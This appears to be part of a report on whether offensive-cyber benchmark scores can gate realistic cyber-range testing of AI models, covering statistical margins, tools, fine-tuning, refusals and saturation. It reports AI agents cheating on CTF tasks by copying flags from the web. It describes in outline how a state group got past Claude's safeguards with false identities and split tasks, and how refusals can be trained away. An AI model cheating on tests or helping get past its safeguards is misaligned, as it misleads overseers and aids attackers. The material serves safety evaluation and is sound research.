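Even if a suite tests the right skills, a low score may understate what a model could do for an attacker. Forty tasks give only a rough measurement, and the model may have had poor tools or too few attempts, or may have refused some tasks. Someone may also train it further after its release. Researchers have measured several of these effects, so a developer can estimate how low a score must be to justify skipping the realistic test.

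### The margin of error on 40 tasks

Meta's Code World Model solved 10 of Cybench's 40 tasks, or 25%. If the tasks are a random sample of similar CTF challenges, the model's success rate on all such challenges could be noticeably higher or lower. Statisticians often describe the plausible range with the Wilson interval. For a share p of n tasks, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

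where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.25 and n = 40, this becomes

(0.25 + 0.048 ± 1.96 × √(0.0047 + 0.0006)) / 1.096 = (0.298 ± 0.143) / 1.096,

or about 14% to 40%. A simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives a similar answer here but breaks down near zero. It would show no uncertainty for a model that solved nothing, whereas the Wilson interval for such a model runs up to about 9%.

Suppose the developer runs the cyber range only if a model solves at least 30% of Cybench, which is 12 of its 40 tasks. A model that solves 10 misses the cut-off, but 30% is well inside its interval, so the miss could easily be due to chance. A model that would solve exactly 30% of all similar challenges has a 44% chance of solving fewer than 12 of these 40, and one that would solve 40% has a 7% chance. The upper end of the interval falls below 30% only if a model solves six tasks or fewer.

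The interval for Cybench is probably too narrow, because its tasks aren't a random sample. They come from four competitions, and tasks by the same organisers may resemble each other. A larger suite reduces the error due to chance. A score of 25% has an interval of about 20% to 31% on NYU CTF Bench's 200 tasks and about 23% to 27% on CyberGym's 1,507 tasks.

Small differences between models mean little for the same reason. Llama 4 Maverick's seven solved tasks give an interval of 9% to 32%, and gpt-oss-120b's 11 give 16% to 43%. These intervals overlap, but because both models attempted the same tasks, a more sensitive comparison counts only the tasks that one model solved and the other didn't. Meta's breakdown by difficulty shows that Llama solved one of the eight hard tasks and gpt-oss-120b solved none, so the split of these tasks favors gpt-oss-120b by at most five to one. If the two models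 were equally good, six such tasks would split at least that unevenly about 22% of the time.

Code World Model solved 10 of the 40 tasks and gpt-oss-120b solved 11, a difference that is even weaker evidence. These results are consistent with Meta's description of the models as comparable, but also with a real difference too small to detect with 40 tasks.

### The tools around the model

Statistical intervals account for chance, but not for a test setup that gives the model less to work with than an attacker would. The best agent in the original NYU CTF Bench study solved 10 of the 200 tasks, or 5%, by *CyberEvolver*'s calculation. In *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks*, Merves, Conaway and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models from seven providers on the same 200 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most, 59%, followed by Gemini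 3 Pro with 52%.

The researchers also compared Ubuntu, a general-purpose version of Linux, with Kali Linux, set up with more than 100 security tools. Kali raised the success rate by 9.5 percentage points, or 19 of the 200 tasks. The same gain on Cybench would be about four tasks, enough to take a model from 10 solved tasks to 14 and past the 30% cut-off. Anyone can download Kali, so a developer that tests on a plain system is underestimating what even an attacker with no budget could do.

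Automatically written prompts and tips for each category of challenge often lowered the score when the model already had good tools. Using one model to plan and another to carry out the plan didn't help meaningfully either. Merves and colleagues conclude that the choice of model and the tools matter most. They add that a score partly reflects how well the model works with the agent's tools and connections, so a capable model may do badly because its commands don't suit the software.

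A developer therefore can't assume that its most elaborate setup gives the highest score. It has to try several setups and keep the best result, as Meta did with the instructions it gave the models. Meta also used the settings each model's makers recommended and allowed long answers so that models had room to reason.

The agent's design also affects the score. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that on NYU CTF Bench, the agent EnIGMA scored 13.5% and another agent, D-CIPHER, scored 19.0%. It attributes the difference to D-CIPHER's division of the work among three agents, each of which handles only part of the information. A developer using an older agent could miss this 5.5-point gain from the software around the model.

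But a setup can raise the score without bringing out more ability. In *CTFusion* (2026), web access nearly doubled D-CIPHER's score on NYU CTF Bench, from 12.6% to 24.1%. *CTFusion* also reports finding 71 attempts to cheat in the logs. In 63 of them the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it used a published solution. Some of the gain is therefore not evidence of hacking skill.

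Faulty tasks can make a model's score too low. *CyberEvolver* removed eight of the 200 NYU tasks because they didn't start reliably. If a developer kept those tasks and counted them as failures, a model that solved all the others would score only 96%. The difference matters little for a model scoring near zero but could decide a close result.

### Attempts, time and computing budget

Developers also differ in how long they let a model keep trying. In *CTO*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) argues that this makes their scores impossible to compare. He reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 system cards estimate pass@12 from 16 attempts at each CTF task, while Anthropic lets its models reason at length before they answer. He writes that neither company states the full budget of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and steps for each task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of attacking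 and defending agents, uses another method.

| Evaluator | Tasks | What counts as success | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 40 Cybench challenges | At least one success in 10 attempts | 15 minutes per attempt, basic tools |
| *Beyond Success Rate* | 39 Cybench challenges | Average of three runs, with up to three answers in each | Basic tools |
| OpenAI, according to Mayoral-Vilches | CTF challenges | pass@12, estimated from 16 attempts | Full budget not given |
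| Mayoral-Vilches | 171 subtasks from Cybench's 40 challenges | One attempt | Five steps, no extended reasoning |

The same model can score very low or high depending on the metric. If a model solved each task exactly once in 16 attempts, its pass@1 would be about 6% and its pass@12 would be 75%, so only its pass@12 would exceed a 30% cut-off.

Mayoral-Vilches chose a small budget of five steps so that others could reproduce his results. With that budget, Anthropic's recent Claude Opus 5.5 solved 50 of the 171 subtasks, or 29.2%, and would have missed a 30% cut-off. Mistral Large 4 solved 54.4%. The two models are unlikely to differ this much in hacking ability. The run with Opus covered only 38 of the 40 challenge environments, and the five-step budget may suit some models' way of working better than others'.

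Mayoral-Vilches also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since he works for Alias Robotics, whose largest security model came first with 56.1%. But he calls these scores floors on what the models can do. He also accepts that the larger budgets in developers' reports are legitimate when the aim is to find a model's maximum, as it is for a gate. In his earlier tests, which allowed three attempts and hundreds of interactions, the strongest models solved more than 80% of 33 whole challenges.

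A tight step limit can hide the reason for a low score. Kolibri-1, an open model, solved nine of the 171 subtasks (5.3%) and ran out of steps without giving an answer on 117. More steps might not have helped, since 22% of its commands repeated the previous one. Its score also depended on the program that read its answers. The benchmark's original program would have credited it with only four subtasks.

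Extra budget doesn't help every model. Meta chose its 15-minute limit after observing that successful attempts usually finished well before then and that more time added almost nothing. Mayoral-Vilches found that extended reasoning changed the results of Mistral Large 4 and his company's largest model by at most one subtask. A developer can check for a plateau by running the suite at two or three budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the developer hasn't found the model's limit.

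On longer attacks, performance may keep improving until the computing budget is very large. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance on two cyber ranges rose steadily each time the computing budget was multiplied and did not level off.

### Further training after release

Developers can limit how customers use and modify a closed model, but not an open one. An open model should therefore be judged by the score it could reach after someone else has trained it further.

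*Feyospace-v1* reports results for three of Alibaba's open Qwen models before and after a seven-person team fine-tuned them for security work. On CyberGym, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rose from 9.8% to 51.3%, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B from 29.1% to 50.1% and Qwen3.8-27B from 54.5% to 63.2%. The models improved less on three CTF suites combined, including Cybench and NYU CTF Bench, gaining 13.0, 11.8 and 6.7 percentage points respectively.

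The model that started as the weakest of the three overtook the second-weakest. A developer using a 30% CyberGym score as the cut-off for realistic testing would have skipped both, although each could exceed 50% after training. Because the CTF gains were smaller, a CTF suite would have shown much less of the change. A developer that fine-tunes a model before testing it should therefore test it on more than one kind of task.

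The figures come from the team that trained the models, and a higher CyberGym score doesn't necessarily mean a model can take over a system. None of the three models reached the top two levels of ExploitBench, which require a model to turn a flaw into a powerful attack. Training by other people can also lower a model's score. In the same report, another Qwen model scored 19.7% on NYU CTF Bench, while two models that others had trained from it scored 23.4% and 4.8%. A single unsuccessful attempt at fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that nobody else could succeed.

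Fine-tuning can also be cheap. Mayoral-Vilches raised a small Qwen model's score on the Cybench subtasks from 7.6% to 21.1%, with Cybench excluded from the training data. He estimates that renting the hardware costs $220 to $630. That estimate leaves out his company's private training data and the staff who built it, which would probably cost an outsider far more.

The starting models are also strong. AISI tested GLM-5.2 in 2026 and judged it the most capable open model for cyber tasks at the time. It also found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. A ten-point gain matters more for such a model than for one that can barely use a command line.

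### Refusals that look like inability

Safety training can lower a score without removing the ability. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) attributes low scores for OpenAI's o1 models to safety filtering. A developer that read those scores as a lack of skill would have misjudged two models that were very good at reasoning for their time.

Partial refusals are harder to notice than open ones. Meta thinks that "soft refusals", in which the model gives general advice instead of acting, may have contributed to gpt-oss-120b's score of zero on Cybench's hard tasks. A grading program that checks only for the flag gives such an answer the same score as a failed attempt.

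A model doesn't reliably recognize its own refusals either. Mayoral-Vilches collected 600 answers from his security model, half to aggressive requests and half to harmless ones. When he asked the model whether each answer was a refusal, it missed about half of the refusals. A separate component trained to make quick decisions classified 96.5% of the answers correctly. The security model refused 13% of the harmless requests, even though he had built it for security work.

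Suppose a model could solve 35% of the tasks in a benchmark but refuses a quarter of them, regardless of difficulty. It would score about 26% and fall below a 30% cut-off. More attempts help if it refuses at random, because it will eventually try each task, but not if it refuses the same tasks every time.

Attackers can get around refusals by lying about their purpose, dividing an attack into steps that look harmless or, with an open model, removing the refusals through further training. The developer can keep refusals from lowering the score by testing a version of the model without the refusal training. If it has no such version, it should read the failed attempts and report refusals separately from technical failures.

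### The espionage campaign of 2025

Evidence from actual misuse is scarce, but one case seems at first to show a failure of testing. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 29, 2025. Its system card reported higher cyber scores than before, but the model still failed the hardest challenges, and red-teamers thought it couldn't conduct mostly autonomous or advanced operations. About six weeks later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do 80% to 90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign.

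Judging by the dates, the attackers probably used a model older than Sonnet 4.5, such as Claude Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4. Anthropic had detected the activity in mid-September, before it released Sonnet 4.5, and the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can run different Claude models. The case still casts some doubt on the red-teamers' conclusion, because Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its predecessors on Anthropic's cyber tests. If an older model could do most of the work in a real campaign, the newer one presumably could too.

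How much doubt this case raises depends on what the people contributed. MITRE, which catalogues known attack methods, records that the operators split the attacks into separate tasks and gave Claude false identities and carefully written instructions to get past its safeguards. Claude then scouted networks, looked for and exploited flaws, collected passwords, moved between machines and extracted data. TechNadu's *Chinese State-Sponsored GTG-1002 Leverages Claude AI and MCP for Cyberespionage* adds that people chose the targets and supervised the main points of escalation.

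The 80% to 90% figure measures the volume of work. The operators did the rest, which included some of the most important decisions, so the model didn't need the strategic ability that Irregular found lacking in models from late 2025.

The tools were also ordinary. According to Anthropic, the group relied mainly on open-source network scanners, password crackers and similar programs, and hardly used malware of its own. A model could be useful in such a campaign without being able to solve the hardest CTF challenges, which often require a new technique. The case suggests that a model can become useful to a skilled group well before it can attack on its own. It is not evidence that a model which fails almost every CTF challenge could be dangerous, because the model still had to run tools and interpret the results, which even easy CTFs test.

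Anthropic had already tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on simulated networks, so this was not a case of a low CTF score wrongly ruling out realistic tests. The red-teamers tested what Claude could do mostly by itself, while the attackers combined it with experienced people. Anthropic may even have known about the campaign when it completed the system card and decided that the campaign didn't count as mostly autonomous.

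Some of the facts are also in dispute. The 80% to 90% figure comes from Anthropic, which has the records but also an interest in how people see its model. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* reported an objection from a competitor's AI expert. According to the same article, the group had about 30 targets and succeeded in only a few cases. Even if Anthropic overstated the model's share of the work, people with a clear goal were using it against real organisations.

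Later misuse supports the same conclusion. Anthropic (2026) reviewed malicious activity, including cyber operations, that it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one involved Fable or the Mythos class, the most capable Claude models. Restrictions on access may explain much of that difference. But a developer can't assume that attackers will wait for its strongest model, and a benchmark threshold that exempts weaker models from realistic tests would leave out models that criminals already use.

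### How far below the cut-off is low enough

Suppose a developer wants to run the range on any model that could solve at least 30% of a CTF suite with good tools and, for an open model, after fine-tuning. If the developer tests a model under weaker conditions, the score must be some margin below 30% before the developer can be reasonably sure that the model is under the threshold. The measured effects allow a rough estimate of that margin.

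If the developer used good tools and fine-tuned the model itself, it mainly has to allow for chance. If it used a plain system, it can lower the threshold by the 9.5 points that Merves and colleagues gained from Kali and require the whole interval to lie below 20.5%. If it also skipped fine-tuning, it can lower the threshold by another 13 points, the largest CTF gain in *Feyospace-v1*, and require the whole interval to lie below 7.5%.

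| How the developer tested the model | Level that the interval must stay below | Highest acceptable score on 40 tasks | Highest acceptable score on 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good tools, fine-tuned | 30% | 6 tasks (15%) | 47 tasks (23.5%) |
| Plain system, fine-tuned | 20.5% | 3 tasks (7.5%) | 29 tasks (14.5%) |
| Plain system, not fine-tuned | 7.5% | None | 7 tasks (3.5%) |

In the last row, even a model that solves none of the 40 tasks isn't clearly below the level, because the interval around its score extends to about 9%. A CTF suite of Cybench's size therefore can't rule out a 30% ability in an open model that the developer tested on a plain system without fine-tuning. For a closed model tested with good tools, a margin of about 15 points is defensible, which would lower the working cut-off from 12 tasks to seven.

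Adding these allowances is crude because they come from different models and suites. Good tools may already provide some of the gain that fine-tuning would bring, which would make the margin too wide. But a weak model with room to improve may gain more than 13 points. CyberGym needs a different margin, since one model gained more than 41 points there. The calculation also leaves out refusals and small budgets, whose effects vary too much between models for a standard allowance. The developer has to remove both as causes of a low score before relying on it.

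A wide margin can lead to unnecessary realistic tests. Meta's four open models solved between seven and 11 tasks, so all of them would reach the lower cut-off of seven and go on to a realistic test. But none fully compromised a single Hack The Box machine, even with detailed hints. Most of those extra tests would probably be false alarms. A developer that wants to rule out danger with 95% confidence needs a wider margin than one that treats the score as statistical evidence and weighs the remaining risk against the cost of a test.

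No margin accounts for an ability that the suite doesn't measure, such as speeding up a skilled team. The developer needs separate evidence about that ability, such as from a session in which experts work with the model.

A low score also becomes less reassuring as agents improve. An earlier RAND study found that AI gave people no statistically significant advantage on offensive cyber tasks, and that people almost never completed the harder ones. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the systems of April 2026 had made such abilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. Those systems had newer models as well as better agents, so the comparison doesn't show how much an old model would gain from better agents alone. Retesting the old model on the same suite with newer agent software would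 show that. If its score then exceeds the cut-off, the developer can still restrict access to a closed model, but can't withdraw an open one that people have already downloaded.

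## What a gate is worth once models pass the benchmark

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved every Cybench task it was given, on every attempt. All models of that strength now pass any Cybench cut-off and go on to realistic tests, so the score no longer helps a developer choose which of them to test. Harder benchmarks exist, but the strongest models are already close to the top score on some of them, and open models follow within months.

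### Cybench from 17.5% to 100%

When Zhang and colleagues published Cybench in August 2024, the best of the eight models they tested solved seven of its 40 tasks without guidance. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared the model with three of its predecessors on the same benchmark.

| Model | Released | Tasks | Attempts per task | Average success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
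| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 40 | 1 | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 35 | 30 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Early 2026 | 35 | 30 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 35 | 30 | 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 35 | 10 | 100% |

The first row isn't strictly comparable with the others. Anthropic left out five tasks because of limits in its computing setup. If Mythos Preview had failed all five, it would have scored 87.5%. Anthropic also found that its grading program had rejected some correct answers, so the corrected scores may differ from those in its earlier reports. Zhang and colleagues used an agent that kept only its last three exchanges with the computer in memory, while Anthropic gave its models a tool for reasoning between steps. These differences probably explain some of the rise, but hardly all of it.

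Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty. If the 35 tasks were a random sample of similar challenges, the Wilson interval for 35 out of 35 would extend down to about 90%.

The number of attempts and the grading also affect which model seems to have reached the ceiling first. According to aiworld.eu, Opus 4.6 reached about 100% on Cybench with 30 attempts per task, and Mythos Preview then did so on the first attempt. In Anthropic's corrected results, Opus 4.6 also averages 100% per attempt, rounded to the nearest point, so the apparent improvement between the two models may have come from the scoring.

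The same article quotes the Opus 4.6 system card as calling Cybench "no longer useful for tracking capability progression", which would date Anthropic's verdict to February 2026. In April, Anthropic wrote that Cybench was saturated and no longer informative enough about the strongest models, and that it was considering whether to keep reporting CTF results at all. It preferred CyberGym and attacks on real code, including a new test on the Firefox browser.

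### Whether the models had seen the answers

Saturation means scores are close to the maximum, whatever the reason. Contamination means a model was trained on the tasks or their solutions, which can raise a score from 10% to 20% as easily as from 90% to 100%.

Cybench is exposed to contamination because its tasks come from competitions held between 2022 and 2024, and its makers published the code, the data and a solution script for every task. A model trained later could have memorised a flag or, more usefully, the trick for finding it. A tester can change the flag so that the memorised one no longer works, but a model that remembers the trick will find the new flag too.

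Zhang and colleagues tried to limit contamination by choosing recent tasks. Nearly half appeared after December 2023, when the training data ended for every model they tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model also had the highest score, but this is weak evidence of contamination because it was one of the strongest models of its day.

A better check would compare a model's success on tasks of similar difficulty published before and after its knowledge cutoff. Cybench no longer allows this comparison for new models. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, about two years after the last Cybench competition.

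There is little evidence that published solutions raised scores. *CTFusion* found agents cheating by looking up answers on the web during the test, which is a different problem. Irregular argues that success on a known flaw can come from a mix of reasoning and recall, which is a good reason for suspicion but doesn't measure the effect. Anthropic reports no contamination check alongside the perfect Cybench score.

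There is better evidence that recall can't be the main explanation. Mythos Preview found flaws in real software that nobody had reported, so there was no solution for it to recall. GPT-6 Astra also did very well on OpenAI's newly assembled set of browser flaws and on many of Irregular's unpublished challenges. Contamination may have helped models saturate Cybench sooner, but models with these abilities would probably have saturated it anyway.

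Private tasks prevent a model from learning the exact solutions, but outsiders can't tell whether two companies used equally hard tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, for example, notes that different companies' scores on Irregular's private CyScenarioBench come from different tasks.

Results from a private test can also stop being comparable over time. If the target is current software, a flaw that a model discovers becomes public once the maintainers fix it, and later models can use that information. Irregular therefore advises against comparing a run from June with one from September, even on the same version of its FrontierCyber benchmark. Private tests, like public ones, saturate when models become good enough.

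### Why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked alike

In the spring of 2026, sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and some concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated its model's abilities. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, examined the dispute by combining about fifteen benchmarks into one index.

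The index builds on the method behind Epoch's general capabilities index, which works like the scoring of an exam in which pupils sit different papers. Each model has an ability A, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness s. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D))).

The fitting procedure finds the values of A, D and s that best reproduce all the published scores. It can compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models' results connect those tests.

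The formula also shows how saturation hides differences in ability. Suppose two models have abilities of 4 and 5, and s is 1. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 0, they should score 98.2% and 99.3%. On a suite of 40 tasks, that gap is less than half a task, too small to distinguish from chance. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 5, they should score 27% and 50%.

Epoch also had to estimate the highest score a model could actually reach on each benchmark. It found that about 5% of CyberGym's task descriptions are too vague, so it treats 95% as a perfect score. For ExploitGym, a newer benchmark, the makers estimated that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow the attack the model must carry out. Epoch set the maximum at 65% and found that using any value from 50% up made little difference to its results.

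On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain, but Epoch considers Mythos Preview clearly better at turning flaws into working attacks.

Epoch gives two reasons why people missed the difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version Anthropic gave its partners in April. Many of the first comparisons also used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. The gap became visible when harder tests appeared.

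The index has weaknesses of its own. It mixes single-attempt scores with scores that allow 8, 12 or 16 attempts, and many of the scores come from the companies that made the models. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from four sources, including a set of 405 flawed financial programs that Anthropic compiled. The index mostly measures how well models exploit flaws, because Epoch found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering them in source code.

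Anthropic's own results show the same problem without any statistical model. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100% on Cybench, so a developer using only that benchmark could not have told them apart, but they scored 67% and 83% respectively on CyberGym. In earlier work on Firefox, Opus 4.6 turned flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably, using four different flaws, in a test that left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences.

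### AISI runs out of hard tasks

In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that its suite of narrow tasks could barely measure the newest models. AISI expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

AISI estimates the horizon by comparing success rates on short and long tasks to find the task length at which the rate falls to 80%. This requires tasks long enough for the model to fail often. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth too after AISI removed its limit on computing. With almost no failures, AISI can't tell from these results whether a model's horizon is 15 hours or 50.

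AISI got a usable estimate only because it restricted the models. It allowed 2.5 million tokens per task, although its cyber range runs use up to 100 million, and it gave the models a simple agent. Without the token limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. A developer could use this method to compare two models that both get top scores under normal conditions. But the lower scores wouldn't show the most that either model can do, so they couldn't rule out danger.

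The lengths are also uncertain, because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, with few timings for the longest ones. AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Leaving out any one model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend doesn't depend on a single result. But AISI couldn't tell whether the jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 was a one-off or the start of a new trend.

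### The harder benchmarks

CyberGym, built from real flaws instead of puzzles, was the obvious replacement for Cybench, but it soon stopped being useful for the strongest models. By June 2026, Epoch suspected that Mythos Preview's 83% was already close to the real maximum. The strongest models cause some kind of crash in more than 95% of tasks, but the instructions don't make clear enough that the model must use the flaw described. By September, Anthropic had dropped CyberGym as saturated, five months after recommending it over Cybench.

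The Firefox test stayed useful only a little longer. Mythos 5.1 produced working attacks in 245 of 250 trials (98%). The test is also smaller than the number of trials suggests. Anthropic found that almost all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws, whichever crash the model had started from. Anthropic then removed those two flaws to make a harder version.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, scores how far a model gets with each attack instead of giving a single pass or fail. It covers 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and for each one the model gets a flawed version of V8 and the patch that repairs it. The model can earn up to 16 points per flaw, for steps that range from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. The grading program repeats each attack with the computer's memory arranged differently, so an attack that relies on a memorised address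 fails.

The ladder distinguishes between weak models as well as between strong ones. Anthropic found in May 2026 that every model it tested could trigger the flaws, but only those since Opus 4.6 could start to turn them into tools for an attack inside V8's sandbox. Mythos 5.1 later averaged 11.8 points out of 16, or 12.6 when the testing software told it to continue after stopping early. It gained full control in 222 of 410 runs. OpenAI has reported 100% for GPT-6 Astra, so ExploitBench may be unable to measure further gains by the strongest model, although the two companies' figures may not measure quite the same thing.

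ExploitGym is larger and harder to exhaust. The version Anthropic describes has 869 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code and an input that triggers the flaw, and must use the flaw to read a secret file. An AI judge then checks that the model used the intended flaw. In Anthropic's runs, the model being tested was also the judge, which could bias the count. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *the vulnpocalypse goes ga* reports that Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws in an earlier version, which is 17% of the total, or about 27% of those Epoch considers exploitable. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5.

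FrontierCyber gives the model a real phone, database or network with its normal defences and no planted flaw. Irregular estimates each challenge's difficulty in advance and revises the estimate after seeing how models attack it. Some models have fully completed challenges. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made progress but completed none, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

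How long a benchmark can serve as a gate depends on how fast models improve. Cybench lasted about 20 months from publication until Anthropic's verdict in April 2026, and CyberGym lasted about 15 months until Anthropic dropped it. If OpenAI's figure for Astra is comparable, ExploitBench lasted about four months.

Progress on CyScenarioBench gives a rough idea of how fast ExploitGym scores might rise. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its CyScenarioBench runs, and Mythos 5.1, released not quite five months later, completed 61.7%. The odds of success rose almost fourfold, from 0.41 to 1.61. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the exploitable flaws and failed on about 427, which gives odds of 0.37. Reaching 90% of those flaws would require odds of 9, about 24 times as high. At the CyScenarioBench rate, that would take 11 months from April 2026, until around March 2027. If progress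 were twice as fast, models would reach 90% in the autumn of 2026, and at half the speed, in early 2028.

This estimate assumes that models improve equally fast on both tests and that Anthropic's CyScenarioBench tasks stayed about as hard. Either assumption could be wrong, but the estimate is more useful than assuming a new benchmark will never need replacing.

| Benchmark | Recent result | Likely use as a gate for the strongest models |
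|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Mythos Preview 83% | Over |
| ExploitBench | Mythos 5.1 gained full control in 54% of runs, OpenAI reports 100% for Astra | Over or nearly over |
| ExploitGym | Mythos Preview 157 of 898 | Until about early 2027 |
| FrontierCyber | Some full solutions, none by Kimi K3 | Longer, if Irregular keeps adding targets |

FrontierCyber may last longest because Irregular can replace its targets. But it needs racks of devices, a way to reset them after every run, and experts to interpret unusual attacks. It is itself a realistic evaluation, so using it as a gate would save little. ExploitGym is a better candidate because it runs automatically, though its six-hour limit per task makes it slower than a set of short puzzles.

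### How a saturated gate fails

The effect of saturation depends on the kind of gate. With a fixed cut-off, such as half of Cybench, every strong model passes and goes on to the range. The developer wastes the small cost of running the benchmark but tests all its strong models, as supporters of universal testing want. Contamination also sends more models to the range, because a memorised solution can turn a fail into a pass but not the reverse. An old benchmark with a fixed cut-off therefore produces more false alarms, but saturation and contamination don't make it miss dangerous models more often.

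A gate that compares each new model with a reference model can wrongly skip a realistic test, which is more dangerous than running an unnecessary one. Suppose a developer had tested Opus 4.6 on a range and decided to test the next model only if it scored higher than Opus 4.6 on Cybench. Mythos Preview could not have scored higher than 100%, so the developer would have skipped the test on a model that was far better at attacking Firefox. Such a gate needs a benchmark on which the reference model still fails a good share of the tasks.

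A developer can safely replace a benchmark if it runs the old and new ones on the same models for a while to see what score on the new benchmark corresponds to the old cut-off. If it waits until every model has saturated the old benchmark, it has no models near the cut-off to compare, unless it can still run earlier ones.

### Small models and the open-weight lag

A saturated benchmark is still useful for some purposes, such as comparing smaller models and confirming that a model has reached a certain level, both of which Irregular mentions. The four open models that Meta tested, for example, scored far below today's leaders on Cybench. A company with a model in that range could still get a low score and learn from it.

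A model isn't necessarily in that range just because its weights are open. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag between leading open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months in 2025. The four-month figure comes from GLM-5.2's results on 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each. On the same tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from cyber ranges, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5. AISI considers that comparison weaker because it has few ranges.

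A gate stays useful for the best open models longer than for the best closed ones, by roughly the length of the lag. Opus 4.6 reached the top of Cybench in February 2026, so the leading open models should have followed between June and September. GLM-5.2 probably did, since it performed like Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels in AISI's suite. If Mythos Preview's 83% in April 2026 was effectively the top of CyberGym, the corresponding period for the leading open models is August to November.

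AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the sudden jump of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A first indication comes from Kimi K3, which AISI tested with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It never gained full control of V8, while the strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. ExploitBench can therefore still distinguish between open models, even if it is no longer hard enough for the best closed ones. The evaluation also found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, so refusals are unlikely to explain the low score.

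Small models are further behind, but fine-tuning can narrow the gap. The fine-tuning in *Feyospace-v1* brought Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to 63.2% on CyberGym, close to the 65% that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two scores come from different test setups, so they may not be strictly comparable. A developer of small open models can still use CyberGym as a gate, but the cut-off has to be low enough to allow for gains from fine-tuning.

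## What realistic tests show that benchmarks do not

A developer gains from running a cyber range only if the result could change what it does next. The strongest models of 2026 all had CTF scores high enough to justify further tests, but those scores didn't establish how dangerous each model was or what protections it needed. The best evidence on what ranges add comes from three ranges that AISI built and two academic collections that also cover weaker models.

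### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps, from a first look at the network to full control of it, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that a person would need about 20 hours for them. AISI allowed each of the strongest models up to 100 million tokens per attempt, twice the limit on its hardest CTFs.

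In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished. Cybench scores didn't show this difference, because both models scored 100%. AISI's expert-level CTFs were still hard enough to be informative, and Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts. AISI described the results as "continued improvement" on CTFs and "significant improvement" on multi-step attacks.

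An attacker with a 30% chance of success on each attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, provided that nobody notices the failures.

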